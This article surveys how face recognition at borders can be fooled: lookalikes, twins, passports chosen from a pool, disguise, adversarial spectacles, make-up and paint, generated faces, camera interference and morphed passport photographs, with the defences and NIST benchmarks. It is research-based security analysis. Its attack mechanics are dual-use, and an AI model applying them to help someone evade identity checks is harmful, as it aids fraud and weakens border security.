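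Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, found a similar effect in an experiment with 376 volunteers and 12 difficult pairs of faces. Volunteers accepted 25 percent of pairs that showed different people when a label said "same person", compared with 19 percent with no label and 17 percent when the label said "different people". The effect was the same whether they thought a computer or a human had supplied the label. They could tell faces apart about as well with labels as without, but a "same person" label made them accept less similar faces as a match. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, report that the influence is stronger when medical masks cover part of the face.

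Software can still improve human decisions on average. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 volunteers judge each pair of faces first alone and then with advice from a simulated system that was right 92.3 percent of the time. The advice raised their accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 percent, still well below the system's own. The volunteers overruled some of its correct answers and often abandoned their own correct answers when it was wrong. On the pairs the system got wrong, their accuracy fell by 31 to 45 percent relative to its unaided level, depending on how long the faces stayed on screen. These last figures are imprecise because the system made only six errors.

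Mueller and colleagues showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, 16 of them mismatched, along with the output of an algorithm that got every pair right, yet no participant scored 100 percent. Those who saw only "match" or "mismatch" became more willing to accept pairs, so they missed more mismatches. Those who saw a similarity score were more cautious about pairs close to the threshold, and Mueller and colleagues recommend showing officers the score.

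These experiments used members of the public who faced no consequences for mistakes, so the size of the effect among border officers is uncertain. But the pairs that fool software are also likely to be hard for people. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, a 2015 follow-up by members of the Sydney team, participants searched for an applicant among similar faces that commercial software had picked from real passport photographs. Untrained participants were wrong more than half the time, and passport officers who made about 60 such checks a day did no better. An officer backing up an automated gate therefore adds less protection than they would if their errors were independent of the software's.

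### Twins, lookalikes and the false match rate

Twins are the hardest lookalikes for software to tell apart, and NIST has tested algorithms on them. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2022) used 5,938 photographs of 698 pairs of twins. Most of the photographs came from a twins festival in the United States, and the rest came from travel and immigration records. NIST set each algorithm's threshold to give an FMR of 1 in 10,000 for unrelated people of the same sex. The table shows results on the festival photographs for five algorithms that do well in NIST's general tests.

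| People compared | Pairs wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Unrelated, same sex | 0.01% |
| Fraternal twins, different sex | 2.9–16.2% |
| Fraternal twins, same sex | 78.3–84.8% |
| Identical twins | 99.5–99.6% |

Fraternal twins share about half their genes, like other brothers and sisters, so the third row suggests that a same-sex sibling close in age would often pass. Mueller and colleagues mention the well-known case of Shamima Begum, who left Britain in 2015 on her older sister's passport. But siblings of different ages would probably score lower than twins, and NIST did not test them. Same-sex fraternal twins made up only 6.7 percent of the festival images, and both twins posed on the same day for high-quality portraits. The immigration photographs were much poorer and did not come from such an event, yet the same-sex twins in them generally scored above the threshold too. Scores fell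 with age in both collections, but not by enough to tell the twins apart.

Identical twins score almost as high as two photographs of one person, so a threshold strict enough to exclude them would also reject honest travellers at rates that Hanaoka and colleagues call operationally useless. They suggest that software could compare skin texture instead, and consider 120 pixels between the eyes enough for this. The festival portraits typically had about 800, but the immigration photographs had about 42.

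The five algorithms date from 2021 and early 2022, and developers have submitted many more since. *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, from Biometric Update, describes the March 2026 edition of NIST's general verification results. Better scores in the general test may not mean better performance on twins, since Hanaoka and colleagues found that algorithms had become more accurate on ordinary photographs without getting better at telling same-sex twins apart.

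Unrelated lookalikes also defeat software more often than random strangers do. Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations*, found that lookalike pairs produced very high similarity scores and significantly raised the false match rate of a state-of-the-art system. They also trained a second program to tell lookalikes from genuine owners using the differences between two templates. Its equal error rate was about 2.7 percent, meaning that at one setting it missed that share of lookalikes and wrongly flagged the same share of honest people. At that setting, an airport with 10,000 honest passengers a day would have about 270 false alarms.

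### Choosing a passport from a pool

Agencies and developers usually calculate a published FMR from randomly paired people, sometimes of the same sex. A short calculation shows how far that can understate the risk from someone who chooses among many passports. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, an impostor who takes one passport at random has a 0.01 percent chance of matching it. If he could compare himself with 100,000 unrelated faces, the expected number of matches would be:

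100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10

If the comparisons were independent, the chance of finding no match would be about 1 in 22,000. The result depends on the threshold. Fysh and Bindemann cite a projection by Frontex, the EU's border agency, that automated gates would falsely accept 0.1 percent of impostors. At that rate, the same pool would contain about 100 matches. At an FMR of one in a million, it would contain 0.1 on average.

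Few smugglers have 100,000 passports, but a smuggler with 500 passports and 200 customers has 100,000 possible pairings. He can again expect about 10 matches at the original FMR. Most of his customers will not match any passport, but he can give the matching passports to those who do.

The calculation includes many passports that the impostor could not plausibly use because of the holder's sex, age or nationality. If excluding these left 10,000 passports, the same FMR would give one expected match instead of ten. But Howard and colleagues note that algorithms are more likely to confuse people of the same sex, age and race, so the FMR in this smaller group should be higher. At the extreme, all ten matches would be in this group, and its FMR would be 1 in 1,000. The realistic number of matches is somewhere between one and ten.

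An impostor whose good photograph scores just above the threshold may still fail at the gate, because a live picture taken at a different angle or in worse light may score below it. An officer may also notice differences that the software missed. Mueller and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between human and algorithmic ratings of similarity, and it was not statistically significant for mismatched pairs, of which they had just 16. A face that a smuggler picks by eye may therefore score poorly at the gate, and an officer may doubt one that scores well.

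A consumer app's report of "95% similarity" between two faces is also weak evidence that a border gate would match them. The percentage is not a probability of passing, and developers can scale it as they like. The algorithm in Mueller and colleagues' experiment gave raw scores from −0.1 to 1, with a threshold of 0.3. To make the scores easier for volunteers to understand, the researchers stretched the scale so that the threshold became 0.5. A raw score of 0.65 then became 0.75, although the faces had not changed. A border gate also uses its own algorithm, threshold and camera.

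### Make-up, disguise and surgery

Someone who cannot find a close enough lookalike may try to change his own face. Impersonation is harder than concealment because the altered face has to resemble one particular photograph. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (2021) similarly notes that impersonating someone through make-up or surgery requires information about the target's face. Most experiments on altered faces, however, compare people with earlier photographs of themselves, so they show how well an alteration conceals someone and how often it would inconvenience an honest traveller.

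There is little evidence on ordinary make-up. The 2021 review describes tests of several older recognition systems on photographs of women with and without make-up. The women were not trying to fool a camera. Make-up designed by computer to mislead a particular model is a different kind of attack.

*On Matching Faces with Alterations due to Plastic Surgery and Disguise* (Suri, Sankaran and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that correctly matched over 87 percent of same-person pairs in a collection of disguised faces, so up to 13 percent of the disguises worked. But this was at an FMR of 1 percent, which is far too loose for a large watchlist. With 10,000 people on the list, each innocent traveller would trigger about 100 false matches. A threshold strict enough for practical use would have missed more of the disguised people.

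These figures are old, and current software would probably do better. Covering part of the face remains a problem in principle, because it removes information the software needs. *Face Beneath the Ink* (2022) cites research in which disguises severely reduced accuracy, especially when they covered the area around the eyes. At a supervised gate, staff can ask a traveller to uncover their face. A disguise is more useful against a camera watching a crowd, because nobody has to stop.

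Cosmetic surgery looked like a serious threat in early tests. *A Survey on Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (2014) cites a 2010 experiment with photographs of 900 people, in which surgery reduced rank-1 accuracy (the share of searches that put the right person first) by 25 to 30 percent. *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias* (2020) describes a test in which early deep-learning systems recognised only about half of patients after surgery, at a false match rate of 0.01 percent.

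Later results were much better. *Face Beneath the Ink* describes a test on mostly passport-quality photographs taken before and after several types of facial surgery. The leading systems of the time remained almost perfect at an FMR of 0.1 percent. That FMR is ten times higher than the one used in the earlier deep-learning test, so the results are not directly comparable. The better photographs probably also explain part of the improvement. *Impact of Facial Tattoos and Paintings on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) also concludes that surgery affects modern commercial and open-source systems less than researchers first reported.

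These studies suggest that a wanted person who has surgery to match someone else's passport could still resemble his own old photograph closely enough for a watchlist search to find him. But the studies used ordinary patients, who presumably wanted to look better and still be recognisable to their friends. They do not show what a surgeon could achieve for someone who wanted to be unrecognisable, or how often surgery could make one person match another's passport, as in cases reported in 2026.

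## Laboratory attacks with inputs computed to fool face recognition

People who have surgery or put on make-up rarely know how this will affect face recognition. An attacker can instead use a computer to search for the change that moves the similarity score furthest, which produces an adversarial example. Researchers have made adversarial examples with digital images and with printed spectacles, stickers, make-up, paint and light, mostly in conditions quite different from those at a border.

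### How the calculation works

Suppose that x is a photograph of the attacker, a is the photograph of him that an agency holds, and f is the network that turns a photograph into a template. The score s compares two templates. To conceal himself, the attacker looks for a change r, within a permitted set R, that makes the score as low as possible:

minimise s(f(x + r), f(a)) over all r in R

For impersonation, the attacker replaces *a* with the target's photograph and makes the score as high as possible. The set *R* defines which changes are allowed. In a digital attack, it usually limits how much each pixel can change, so that people do not notice. In a physical attack, it usually confines the change to one area, such as a pair of spectacle frames, where the colours can be strong.

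*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) cites one explanation for why these attacks work, which is that slight changes to each input add up to a large change in a network's output. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels contains 37,632 colour values. If a barely visible change to each value lowered the score by 0.00001, together the changes would lower it by about 0.38. An honest traveller's score would then drop from 0.96 to 0.58, below a threshold of 0.60. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, so the computer calculates whether to raise or lower each value, changes them all slightly and repeats the calculation.

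Working out those directions exactly requires the network's internal numbers, so the attack is white-box. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, note that attackers often lack this access because designers usually keep their models private. A black-box attacker can send pictures to the target system and learn from the scores or decisions it returns. He can also compute the input on his own model and try it on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Networks trained for the same task tend to share some weaknesses, so transfer attacks often work, but usually less well than white-box attacks.

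A physical attack also has to work when captured by a camera. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, stickers bend, heads turn, and the light changes between the laboratory and the checkpoint. The camera then resizes and compresses the picture. A pattern that depends on exact pixel values can lose its effect at any of these steps. Designers therefore look for a pattern that works on average across many simulated sizes, angles and light levels. Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, call this the most successful approach to physical attacks. Many researchers still test their attacks only digitally. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), which presents an attack that uses a phone's screen, objects that such tests fail to represent how real cameras behave.

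### Spectacles, a hat and make-up

In the best-known early attack, Sharif and colleagues printed spectacle frames in colours computed to fool face recognition, and three of the researchers wore them. They tested the frames on two networks adapted from a leading face recognition model. They had trained one to recognise 10 people and the other 143, including the wearers in both cases. The researchers had full access to both networks, which identified about 97 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

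All three wearers avoided recognition at least 80 percent of the time. Impersonation was less consistent. A South Asian woman passed as a Middle Eastern man and a white man passed as a white actress, each in about 88 percent of attempts, but a Middle Eastern man passed as a white actor in only 16 percent.

These networks chose the most likely person from a short list, so an impostor could succeed by resembling the target more than he resembled anyone else on it. At a passport gate, he must instead score above a threshold against one particular photograph. Sharif and colleagues also report impersonation in a commercial system whose workings they did not know. In a follow-up, *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), they trained a network to design the frames. According to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026), this network learned from pictures of real spectacles, which helped with goals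 that are hard to express in a formula, such as not attracting attention.

Komkov and Petiushko used a printed sticker on a hat to try to conceal the wearer's identity from ArcFace, which they considered the best public face recognition model of the time. With full access to the model, they computed a separate sticker for each of ten people aged 5 to 36. In most cases, the sticker lowered the wearer's similarity score with their own photograph by more than 0.5 compared with the hat alone. The two exceptions were children under ten, whose scores were lower to begin with.

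The researchers gave no success rate because it depends on the threshold. Suitable thresholds for this model ranged from 0.328, where the false match rate was 10 percent, to 0.823, where it was 0.1 percent. Only one of the ten people still scored above 0.2 with the sticker on, so the other nine would have escaped recognition even at the lowest threshold.

Those photographs showed full faces in even light. Four of the ten people then posed at different head angles and in different light. The stickers worked less well but still lowered the scores, although Komkov and Petiushko warn that this test was too small to support firm conclusions. The stickers also had a weaker effect on other models.

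Airport staff often ask people to take off hats and spectacles, so Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) tried make-up in everyday colours instead in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*. They used one public model, FaceNet, to compute a design for each of ten men and ten women, and tested the designs on another, ArcFace. A make-up artist copied each design onto the participant's face, and the participant walked down a corridor past two cameras. The watchlist contained two photographs of each participant and several thousand other people.

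| Participants' faces | Video frames in which the system recognised them |
|---|---|
| No make-up | 47.57% |
| Random make-up, at least as strong | 33.73% |
| Computed make-up | 1.22% |

The percentages are shares of the frames in which the software had found a face, not shares of people. The system raised an alarm once it had recognised someone in seven frames. In a walk with 100 usable frames, the average rates would give about 48 recognised frames without make-up, 34 with random make-up and one with the computed design, so only the computed design would have prevented an alarm. In the digital version of the test, random make-up hid no one and computed make-up hid all 20 people.

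This is stronger evidence about border checks than the earlier experiments, because the participants were moving and the make-up was computed on a different model from the one it had to fool. But all the participants were between 20 and 28 years old, and the test covered only concealment. Guetta and colleagues also judged for themselves that the make-up looked natural, and did not report whether a guard would have noticed it.

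### Projected light and painted faces

Several teams have used projected light instead of printed patterns. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an early test with 50 subjects, in which projected patterns fooled two open-source systems and one commercial one. The researchers demonstrated both white-box and black-box versions of the attack. A newer method, ProjAttacker, projects a computed three-dimensional mask onto the face. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues note in *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) that this method needs special equipment and controlled lighting.

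*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, October 2026) adapts Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion that makes an image appear to float in space. Fitzsimmons and Czajka report high rates of impersonation against leading algorithms without triggering presentation attack detection or morphing attack detection. However, the dataset they describe consists of face images of 100 people, re-captured with and without the projection, so it does not show whether the illusion would work on a living, moving face or whether an officer standing nearby would notice it.

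Movement is a particular problem for attacks that use projected light. *VIPA* (2026) notes that earlier inconspicuous projector attacks assumed a single, static view, and presents a method designed to work from several views. Its targets are objects, so it does not show whether the method would work on a person who blinks, talks or turns towards an officer.

The most informative recent experiment compares simulated face paint with real paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues looked for a single painted pattern that would conceal any face. They first used an image generator to simulate the paint on 92 photographs of 32 people. They then painted 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs. These showed faces without paint, with a random pattern and with two computed patterns, in five poses and at two distances. They tested ten public face recognition models. The table shows how often some of these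 models still recognised people who wore the most effective pattern.

| Model | No paint | Simulated paint | Real paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| IResNet18 | 100% | 16.8% | 97.2% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 11.7% | 95.0% |
| FaceNet, first version | 98.6% | 3.5% | 55.3% |
| FaceNet, second version | 99.5% | 16.2% | 48.7% |
| TransFace | 100% | 49.7% | 90.7% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 26.2% | 80.2% |

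IResNet18 missed five people in six in the simulation but about one in 36 on real faces, so the simulation would have given a badly misleading estimate for that model. The simulation was more useful for ranking patterns, since the one that did best there also did best on real faces. A random pattern reduced average accuracy only to 94.9 percent, so most of the effect came from computing the pattern to fool face recognition.

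The test conditions favoured the software, because each person's photographs all came from the same day, the lighting was good, and the researchers had set the thresholds to suit these volunteers. Several participants found that their phones no longer recognised them, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that this is because phones use stricter thresholds. They expect the paint to work better against searches of very large galleries, which also use stricter thresholds. At a border, that would make a large watchlist easier to evade than a passport gate. But the researchers had protests and parades in mind, and border staff would stop a traveller with a painted face well before face recognition made any difference.

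### Faces that exist only as images

In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) generated digital images of people who do not exist. The software accepts these faces as the target, although they look unlike the target and are sometimes of the other sex.

The method relies on the geometry of templates. Each template is a point in a space of d dimensions. Kim and colleagues conjecture, with some experimental support, that faces with a shared feature, such as being female, fill a smaller region with only k dimensions. If one picks a template at random and finds the nearest point in that region, the typical similarity between the two is

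√(k/d)

If k is a quarter of d, the similarity is about 0.5. The researchers say many systems accept pairs at about 0.34, so the region should usually contain a face that matches the target. An attacker can locate it by comparing the target's photograph with 100 prepared faces, just as distances to several known landmarks reveal a position on a map.

The team tested this on a commercial face comparison service. With celebrity portraits, 92 to 99 percent of the generated faces matched at the service's default threshold, depending on the chosen feature. At the strict threshold the provider recommends for law enforcement, 9 to 41 percent matched. Without access to the service's scores, the success rates were 22 to 63 percent at the default threshold and 1 to 7 percent at the strict one. In the team's main test, which used other collections of photographs, the strict threshold kept success below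 14 percent even when the attacker could see the scores.

The authors emphasise that the attack needs only 100 comparisons per target, submitted in a single batch. This count excludes a preparatory step in which the attacker compares the prepared faces with one another, which takes up to 10,000 comparisons. The attacker needs to do this only once per system, but an operator who monitors users could notice it.

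Kim and colleagues also used generated pictures of themselves as profile photographs on dating services. The services compared these pictures with the researchers' live faces and verified the accounts, although the person in the picture looked different. A similar picture on a passport application might pass a later automated check, but it would not fool an officer who compared it with the traveller, a problem that morphs solve.

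### Interference with the camera

An attacker can also disturb the camera's electronics. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, July 2026) describes using radio-frequency interference to distort the pictures from a phone camera. The researchers pointed the camera at the faces of 50 people on a laptop screen, rather than at live participants, and held the transmitter within three centimetres of the phone.

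The researchers report that the false non-match rate (FNMR) rose to 100 percent, but only for one of seven recognition programs, a general-purpose image model. The rate for a commercial program rose from 0 to 22 percent. Rates for three others rose from 5 or 6 percent to about 8, but varied so much that the difference may mean little. Two programs were unaffected. These figures are for a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1 percent, which the researchers estimated from 1,225 comparisons between different people, so the threshold depended on about one false match.

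The test also compared frames from the same video clip with one another, so it shows that interference can make a camera's pictures inconsistent, but not how a distorted picture would score against a clean passport photograph. Even if the picture scored badly, the gate would refer the traveller to an officer. Interference would be more useful against a watchlist camera, though the attacker would have to get very close to the camera.

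The two programs that resisted interference were trained with ArcFace's method, and Fitzsimmons and Czajka recommend it as the best defence. But the hat and the computed make-up both defeated an ArcFace model, so a buyer who wants a robust system has to ask which attacks the developer tested.

### Defences and the attacker who knows them

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples, labelled with the correct person, to the training pictures so that the network learns to ignore changes of that type. Kilany and Mahfouz note that training takes longer and that the model remains vulnerable to attacks produced in other ways. For instance, training on faint digital noise does little to protect a model against attacks that use spectacle frames.

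Other defences act before recognition, either by using a separate program to look for signs of manipulation or by blurring or reconstructing the picture to remove the attacker's changes. Cleaning every picture in this way also removes detail from honest travellers' faces, which can raise the FNMR. Kilany and Mahfouz describe systems that clean only the pictures a detector has flagged, but any manipulated picture the detector misses then reaches recognition uncleaned.

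An agency can also use several recognition models, but as with other layers of checks, they add less protection when they share weaknesses. The strongest paint pattern lowered the accuracy of all ten models that Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested. Kim and colleagues found that some faces consistently resist transfer attacks, which suggests that others are consistently easy to attack. When the models disagree, the right response depends on the threat. The agency should require every model to accept a traveller at a gate to stop impersonation. It should investigate a watchlist match from any model to stop concealment, although this will cause more false alarms.

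A second sensor can provide different evidence. Depth cameras can reveal that a printed face is flat, and near-infrared cameras record light that people cannot see, so a colour pattern may not show up in their images. In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif (2023) pointed out that the robustness of near-infrared recognition was unknown, although many people assumed it was safer because its images vary less. They designed physical attacks to test it. Depth sensing does not stop every attack either. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe AT3D, a method for computing a three-dimensional shape that the attacker prints and wears, which can evade both recognition and checks for fake faces.

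Kim and colleagues suggest defences against their attack. A service can return only "accept" or "reject", add noise to its scores, or raise the threshold. If the threshold is τ, the attack needs a region with at least dτ² dimensions, so doubling the threshold quadruples the dimensions and comparisons the attacker needs. Raising the threshold of an existing model would reject too many honest users, so the team trained a prototype for a higher threshold from the start. This reduced the attack's success by more than 80 percent.

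These results are weak evidence that a defence works unless the testers attacked the defended system with full knowledge of the defence. An attacker who knows that a detector is present can include its output in the calculation and search for a change that fools both the detector and the recognition model. *Projecting Trouble* (2018), a paper on light-based attacks, reports that researchers defeated seven of eight defences announced at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 within a week of their publication. The developers had tested those defences, but evidently not against an opponent who adapted to them. Tests that reuse old adversarial pictures also fail to show whether a defence can withstand such an opponent.

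### From the laboratory to the border

None of these teams attacked a working border gate. An evader there usually does not know the model or the threshold and cannot see his score, so he has to rely on transfer. *Face De-Identification* notes that flat accessories, such as printed spectacle frames, are less effective against commercial systems. The fall from 41 percent to 7 percent or less in Kim and colleagues' strictest test gives a rough idea of how much losing access to the scores hinders an attacker. Secrecy would help less if the supplier sold the same software to other customers, because an attacker could then practise on it.

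The controlled light and frontal pose at a gate give the software good pictures and make it hard to project anything onto a face unnoticed. But they also resemble the fixed conditions in which the hat sticker worked best, and an attacker who knows how the gate will photograph him has fewer variations to plan for.

An officer can counter most of the accessories by asking the traveller to take them off. The main exception is computed make-up. Sharif and colleagues add that an inconspicuous attack is easy to deny, because the wearer can blame a failed match on the software. This excuse protects him from an accusation, but he still has to go through the manual check that follows.

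A traveller also gets one attempt per crossing, whereas the experiments report averages over many images. Even with the spectacle frames' 80 percent success rate, an evader would fail at one crossing in five on average. An evader who cannot practise on the real system also does not know what his own success rate would be.

Remote enrolment weakens almost all of these obstacles. An applicant at home chooses the light and the camera, no officer sees what he is wearing, and he may be able to try again after a rejection. A method that works one time in five would then give him a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. If the system accepts an uploaded picture, he doesn't need a physical attack at all, and the much higher success rates of digital attacks become relevant. He still doesn't know which model the system uses, but repeated attempts can reveal something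 about it. Agencies can limit these risks by capping attempts, withholding scores and taking a new photograph under supervision before they rely on the enrolled one.

Travellers do not stop in walk-through corridors, so staff have less opportunity to look closely or ask them to remove a hat, and make-up that would pass unnoticed in a crowd becomes more practical. But the attacker still does not know the model or threshold, and the attack has to work from more angles. The corridor's cameras also record many pictures of each person. At the average recognition rate in Guetta and colleagues' experiment, one camera recording ten frames a second would take nearly a minute to produce the seven recognised frames that triggered an alarm. An operator could require fewer recognised frames to catch more people in disguise, but more innocent travellers would set off the alarm.

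## Passport photographs blended from two faces: experiments and public benchmarks

Unlike the computer-generated faces just described, a morph resembles both of the people in it, so it can get past an officer as well as the software. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the attack with a story about a man wanted by the police who wants to fly but realises that his own passport would get him arrested, so he calls a good friend. In the attack, the friend applies for a passport with a photograph blended from both their faces. The official issues the passport because the picture looks like the applicant, and the wanted man then travels on it.

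Raja, Ferrara and colleagues (2020) report in *Morphing Attack Detection* that the researchers defeated commercial face recognition software with a set of morphs. Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues (2019), in *Face Recognition Systems under Morphing Attacks*, call this the first thorough investigation of how vulnerable commercial systems are to morphs. Later studies measured how often the attack works.

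A passport issued with a blended photograph doesn't need to be forged or altered afterward. Ferrara and Franco (2022) point out in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing* that the document passes every optical and electronic check because the deception took place during the application. The chip's digital signature is valid even though the photograph it protects combines two people's faces.

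### Why one photograph matches two people

The templates described earlier give a rough explanation. Suppose that a and b are the templates of two people, each of length 1, and that s is the similarity between them. If the template of the morph lies halfway between a and b, its similarity to each of them is

√((1 + s)/2)

For two people with no similarity, s is 0 and the morph scores 0.71 against both. A live photograph never reproduces the source photograph exactly, so the score at a gate is lower. If each person's live photograph scores 0.9 against their own source photograph, and the difference is unrelated to the other person's face, the score against the morph is 0.9 × 0.71, or 0.64, which passes the middle threshold of 0.60 in the invented table above.

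A stricter threshold of 0.70 would stop this morph, but according to the same table it would also reject 5 percent of honest travellers. It would not stop a morph of two people who look somewhat alike (s = 0.3), because the score at the gate would rise to 0.73. If the photograph blended three unrelated faces, each person would score only about 0.52. Ngan and Grother consider morphs of two people the most relevant case, although some software can blend any number of faces.

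Scores from real networks follow a similar pattern, although the networks do not place every blended photograph exactly halfway between its sources. Scherhag and colleagues show an example from a commercial program with a threshold of 0.5, corresponding to a false match rate of 0.1 percent. The two people scored 0.03 against each other, while four other photographs of them scored between 0.75 and 0.94 against the blended photograph.

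The applicant also has to convince an official that the photograph shows only him. Ngan and Grother note that a blend of a man and a woman would probably make an alert official suspicious, while a blend of two people of the same sex and similar age and race is much harder to notice. The attacker therefore needs an accomplice who looks reasonably like him, has the right nationality and a clean record, and is willing to submit a fraudulent application in his own name.

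### Landmark, GAN and diffusion morphs

The oldest method relies on landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. Software finds these points in both photographs, shifts the two faces until the points coincide, and mixes the colours. Where it has misplaced a point or has none, the faces do not line up, which can leave a faint second hairline or a double edge around an iris. Ngan and Grother also mention inconsistent skin texture and flaws around the nostrils, lips and eyebrows. Examiners and detectors can look for these traces, but a carefully finished morph may have none that people can see.

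A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other, one to generate faces and the other to tell them from real photographs. After training, the generator can turn a list of numbers into a realistic face. To make a morph, software finds the list that reproduces each person's face, averages the two lists and generates a face from the result. This avoids misaligned landmarks, but Ferrara and Franco consider it harder to control how closely the morph resembles each person. They cite a test of one face recognition system in which both people matched 100 percent of landmark morphs, 65 percent of morphs from an early GAN method and 93 to 94 percent from a later one designed to preserve identity.

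Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. At a workshop in May 2026, Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology said they can produce morphs without the flaws of older methods, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. The article adds that diffusion morphs are the hardest to detect, "reaching up to 99.8 percent" in his tests, but does not specify what the percentage measures. It may be the share of morphs that fooled face recognition, which would add little, since landmark morphs had already reached 100 percent in the test that Ferrara and Franco cite. It would be much more serious if a detector had missed that share. Until the measure is clear, the figure is poor evidence that detection fails against diffusion morphs.

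### How often both people match

The usual measure of vulnerability is the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR), the share of morphs that both people match. If s₁ and s₂ are the two people's scores against a morph and τ is the threshold, then

MMPMR = (number of morphs with s₁ > τ and s₂ > τ) / (number of morphs)

In the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR), a morph that matches only one of the two people whose faces were blended counts as a failure, because they could not share the passport. If 95 of 100 morphs match the applicant and 70 match his accomplice, the MMPMR is at most 70 percent.

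Ferrara and Franco measured it for three commercial programs that had done very well in NIST's general tests. They set each program's threshold to give a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1 percent, following Frontex's guidelines for automated gates. The table shows the average for the three programs.

| Morphs tested | Photographs they were compared with | Average MMPMR |
|---|---|---|
| 80, retouched by hand | One of each person | 95.0% |
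| 2,175, made automatically | One of each person | 92.7% |
| 100, printed and scanned | Several of each person | 61.0% |
| 2,045, digital | Ten of each person, from simulated border gates | 55.4% |
| 3,703, printed and scanned | Ten of each person, from simulated border gates | 52.2% |

The tests in the last two rows most closely resemble a border check. Their gate photographs varied in lighting and some were in black and white, which probably made the morphs harder to match. The rates were also lower because many of these morphs favoured one of the two people. In the digital set, both people matched 80 percent of the morphs that blended their faces equally, but only 32 percent of those that drew mainly on one. A photograph that looks more like the applicant is therefore safer for an attacker at the passport office but less likely to match the other person at the gate. Still, 32 percent is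 more than 300 times the rate at which the same programs would accept a random stranger.

In the digital gate set, the morphs' success rate ranged from 46 to 69 percent across the three programs, and was higher for morphs of women (61 percent) than for morphs of men (51 percent). Ferrara and Franco warn that a real attacker could do better than these averages, because he needs only one good morph and can discard the rest.

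A single rate also doesn't show how reliable each morph is. An attacker usually doesn't know which program a border uses, and a morph that matches on one attempt in three is risky to travel on. The international standard ISO/IEC 20059:2025 therefore describes another measure, the Morphing Attack Potential, which is a table with the number of attempts along one side and the number of face recognition systems along the other. Each cell gives the share of morphs that both people match in at least that many attempts on at least that many systems. In an invented set of 100 morphs, 90 might succeed at least once on at least one of four systems, while only 20 succeed in all five attempts on all four. Those 20 are the most dangerous because they would probably work even if the attacker didn't know which system the border uses.

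### More accurate software is still vulnerable

NIST has tested face recognition on morphs for years and compares each algorithm's MMPMR with the share of honest people it rejects. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, a report on the second day of the May 2026 workshop, describes results for five leading developers over seven years. Over that time, their algorithms came to reject far fewer honest people but had become little, if at all, less vulnerable to morphs. An earlier NIST presentation, Grother, Ngan and Watson's *State of the Art in Biometrics*, reports that every modern algorithm NIST had tested was vulnerable, as were the working systems that other parts of the US government tested.

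Scherhag and colleagues attribute this to the software's ability to generalise. Developers train a network to recognise the same person after ten years, in bad light or with a different expression, so it must tolerate large differences between two photographs. A morph differs from each of its source photographs by less than the network tolerates.

Developers can make software less tolerant, but it then rejects more honest travellers. *FRVT MORPH*, a set of slides by Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), compares a general algorithm with one designed to resist morphs, both at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01 percent. The general algorithm matched 39 percent of morphs to both contributors (its MMPMR) and rejected 1.2 percent of honest people. The resistant one matched 4.8 percent of morphs but rejected 11.2 percent of honest people. At an airport with 10,000 honest passengers a day, the first would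 send about 120 of them to an officer and the second about 1,120. These algorithms are several years old, but the May 2026 results suggest that developers still have no easy way to avoid the trade-off.

On the first day of the same workshop, Annalisa Franco, who co-wrote *The Magic Passport*, reported slightly more hopeful early results with the Morphing Attack Potential. Face recognition systems were getting better at resisting morphs, though the attacks were improving too. Her measure differs from NIST's, so both findings could be right. NIST also hopes the problem may disappear if developers can make software that tells twins apart. Such software would have to use fine details that a blended face does not share with either person, but the twins tests described earlier showed little progress.

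### How NIST tests morph detectors

Since face recognition does not stop morphs, many developers have turned to separate software for morphing attack detection (MAD). A single-image detector looks for traces of blending in the suspect photograph alone, for example when a passport office receives an application. A differential detector also uses a photograph known to be genuine, such as the one a border gate has just taken, and can look for signs that the passport photograph contains another person's face as well as the traveller's.

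NIST's *FATE MORPH* is the main public benchmark for both. It measures the morphing attack classification error rate (MACER), which is the share of morphs that a detector misses, and the bona fide sample classification error rate (BSCER), which is the share of genuine photographs that it wrongly flags. As with face comparison, a stricter threshold lowers one and raises the other, so a MACER can only be interpreted alongside the BSCER at which NIST measured it. The benchmark's summary table, last updated in January 2026, uses a BSCER of 0.3 percent.

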